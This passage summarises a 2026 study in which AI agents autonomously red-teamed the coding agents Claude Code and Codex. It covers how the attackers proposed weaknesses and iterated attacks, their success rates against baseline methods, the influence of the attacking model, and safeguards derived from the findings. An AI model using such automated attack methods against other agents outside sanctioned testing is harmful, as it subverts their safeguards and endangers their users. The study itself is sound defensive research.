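Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) automated more of the work in *Agent Hacks Agents*. Their AI agents attacked two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three models. The attackers chose which case to work on, proposed a weakness, wrote an attack, studied the result and decided what to try next. They could continue for up to 100 rounds without a person approving each step.

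People had still chosen the scenarios, the definition of success and the spending limits in advance. They had also decided what an attacker could change and how often it had to confirm a finding. Like GPT-Red, the agents did not have to decide which harms to look for in a new product.

After the search, Mao and colleagues allowed one attack on each new case. Attacks based on their agents' findings succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. Their agents had also used fewer queries during the search. No human attackers took part, but the researchers replayed the attacks published with each set of scenarios. On one of the three sets, the published attacks did slightly better than the agents' attacks.

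Mao and colleagues' choice of attacking model explains part of their method's lead. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of the competing methods used Qwen 3.7 Max to search for attacks. When they repeated part of the comparison using Qwen as the attacker for their own method too, it tied with the best competitor on one set of scenarios and led by about one percentage point on another and eleven on the third.

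People also designed the defenses. Mao and colleagues used the agents' explanations of why attacks had worked to write safeguards, such as checking a user's authority before a sensitive action. With these in place, the attacks' average success rate on one set of scenarios fell from 76% to 35%. The researchers measured this drop by replaying the same attacks, not by adapting them to the safeguards.
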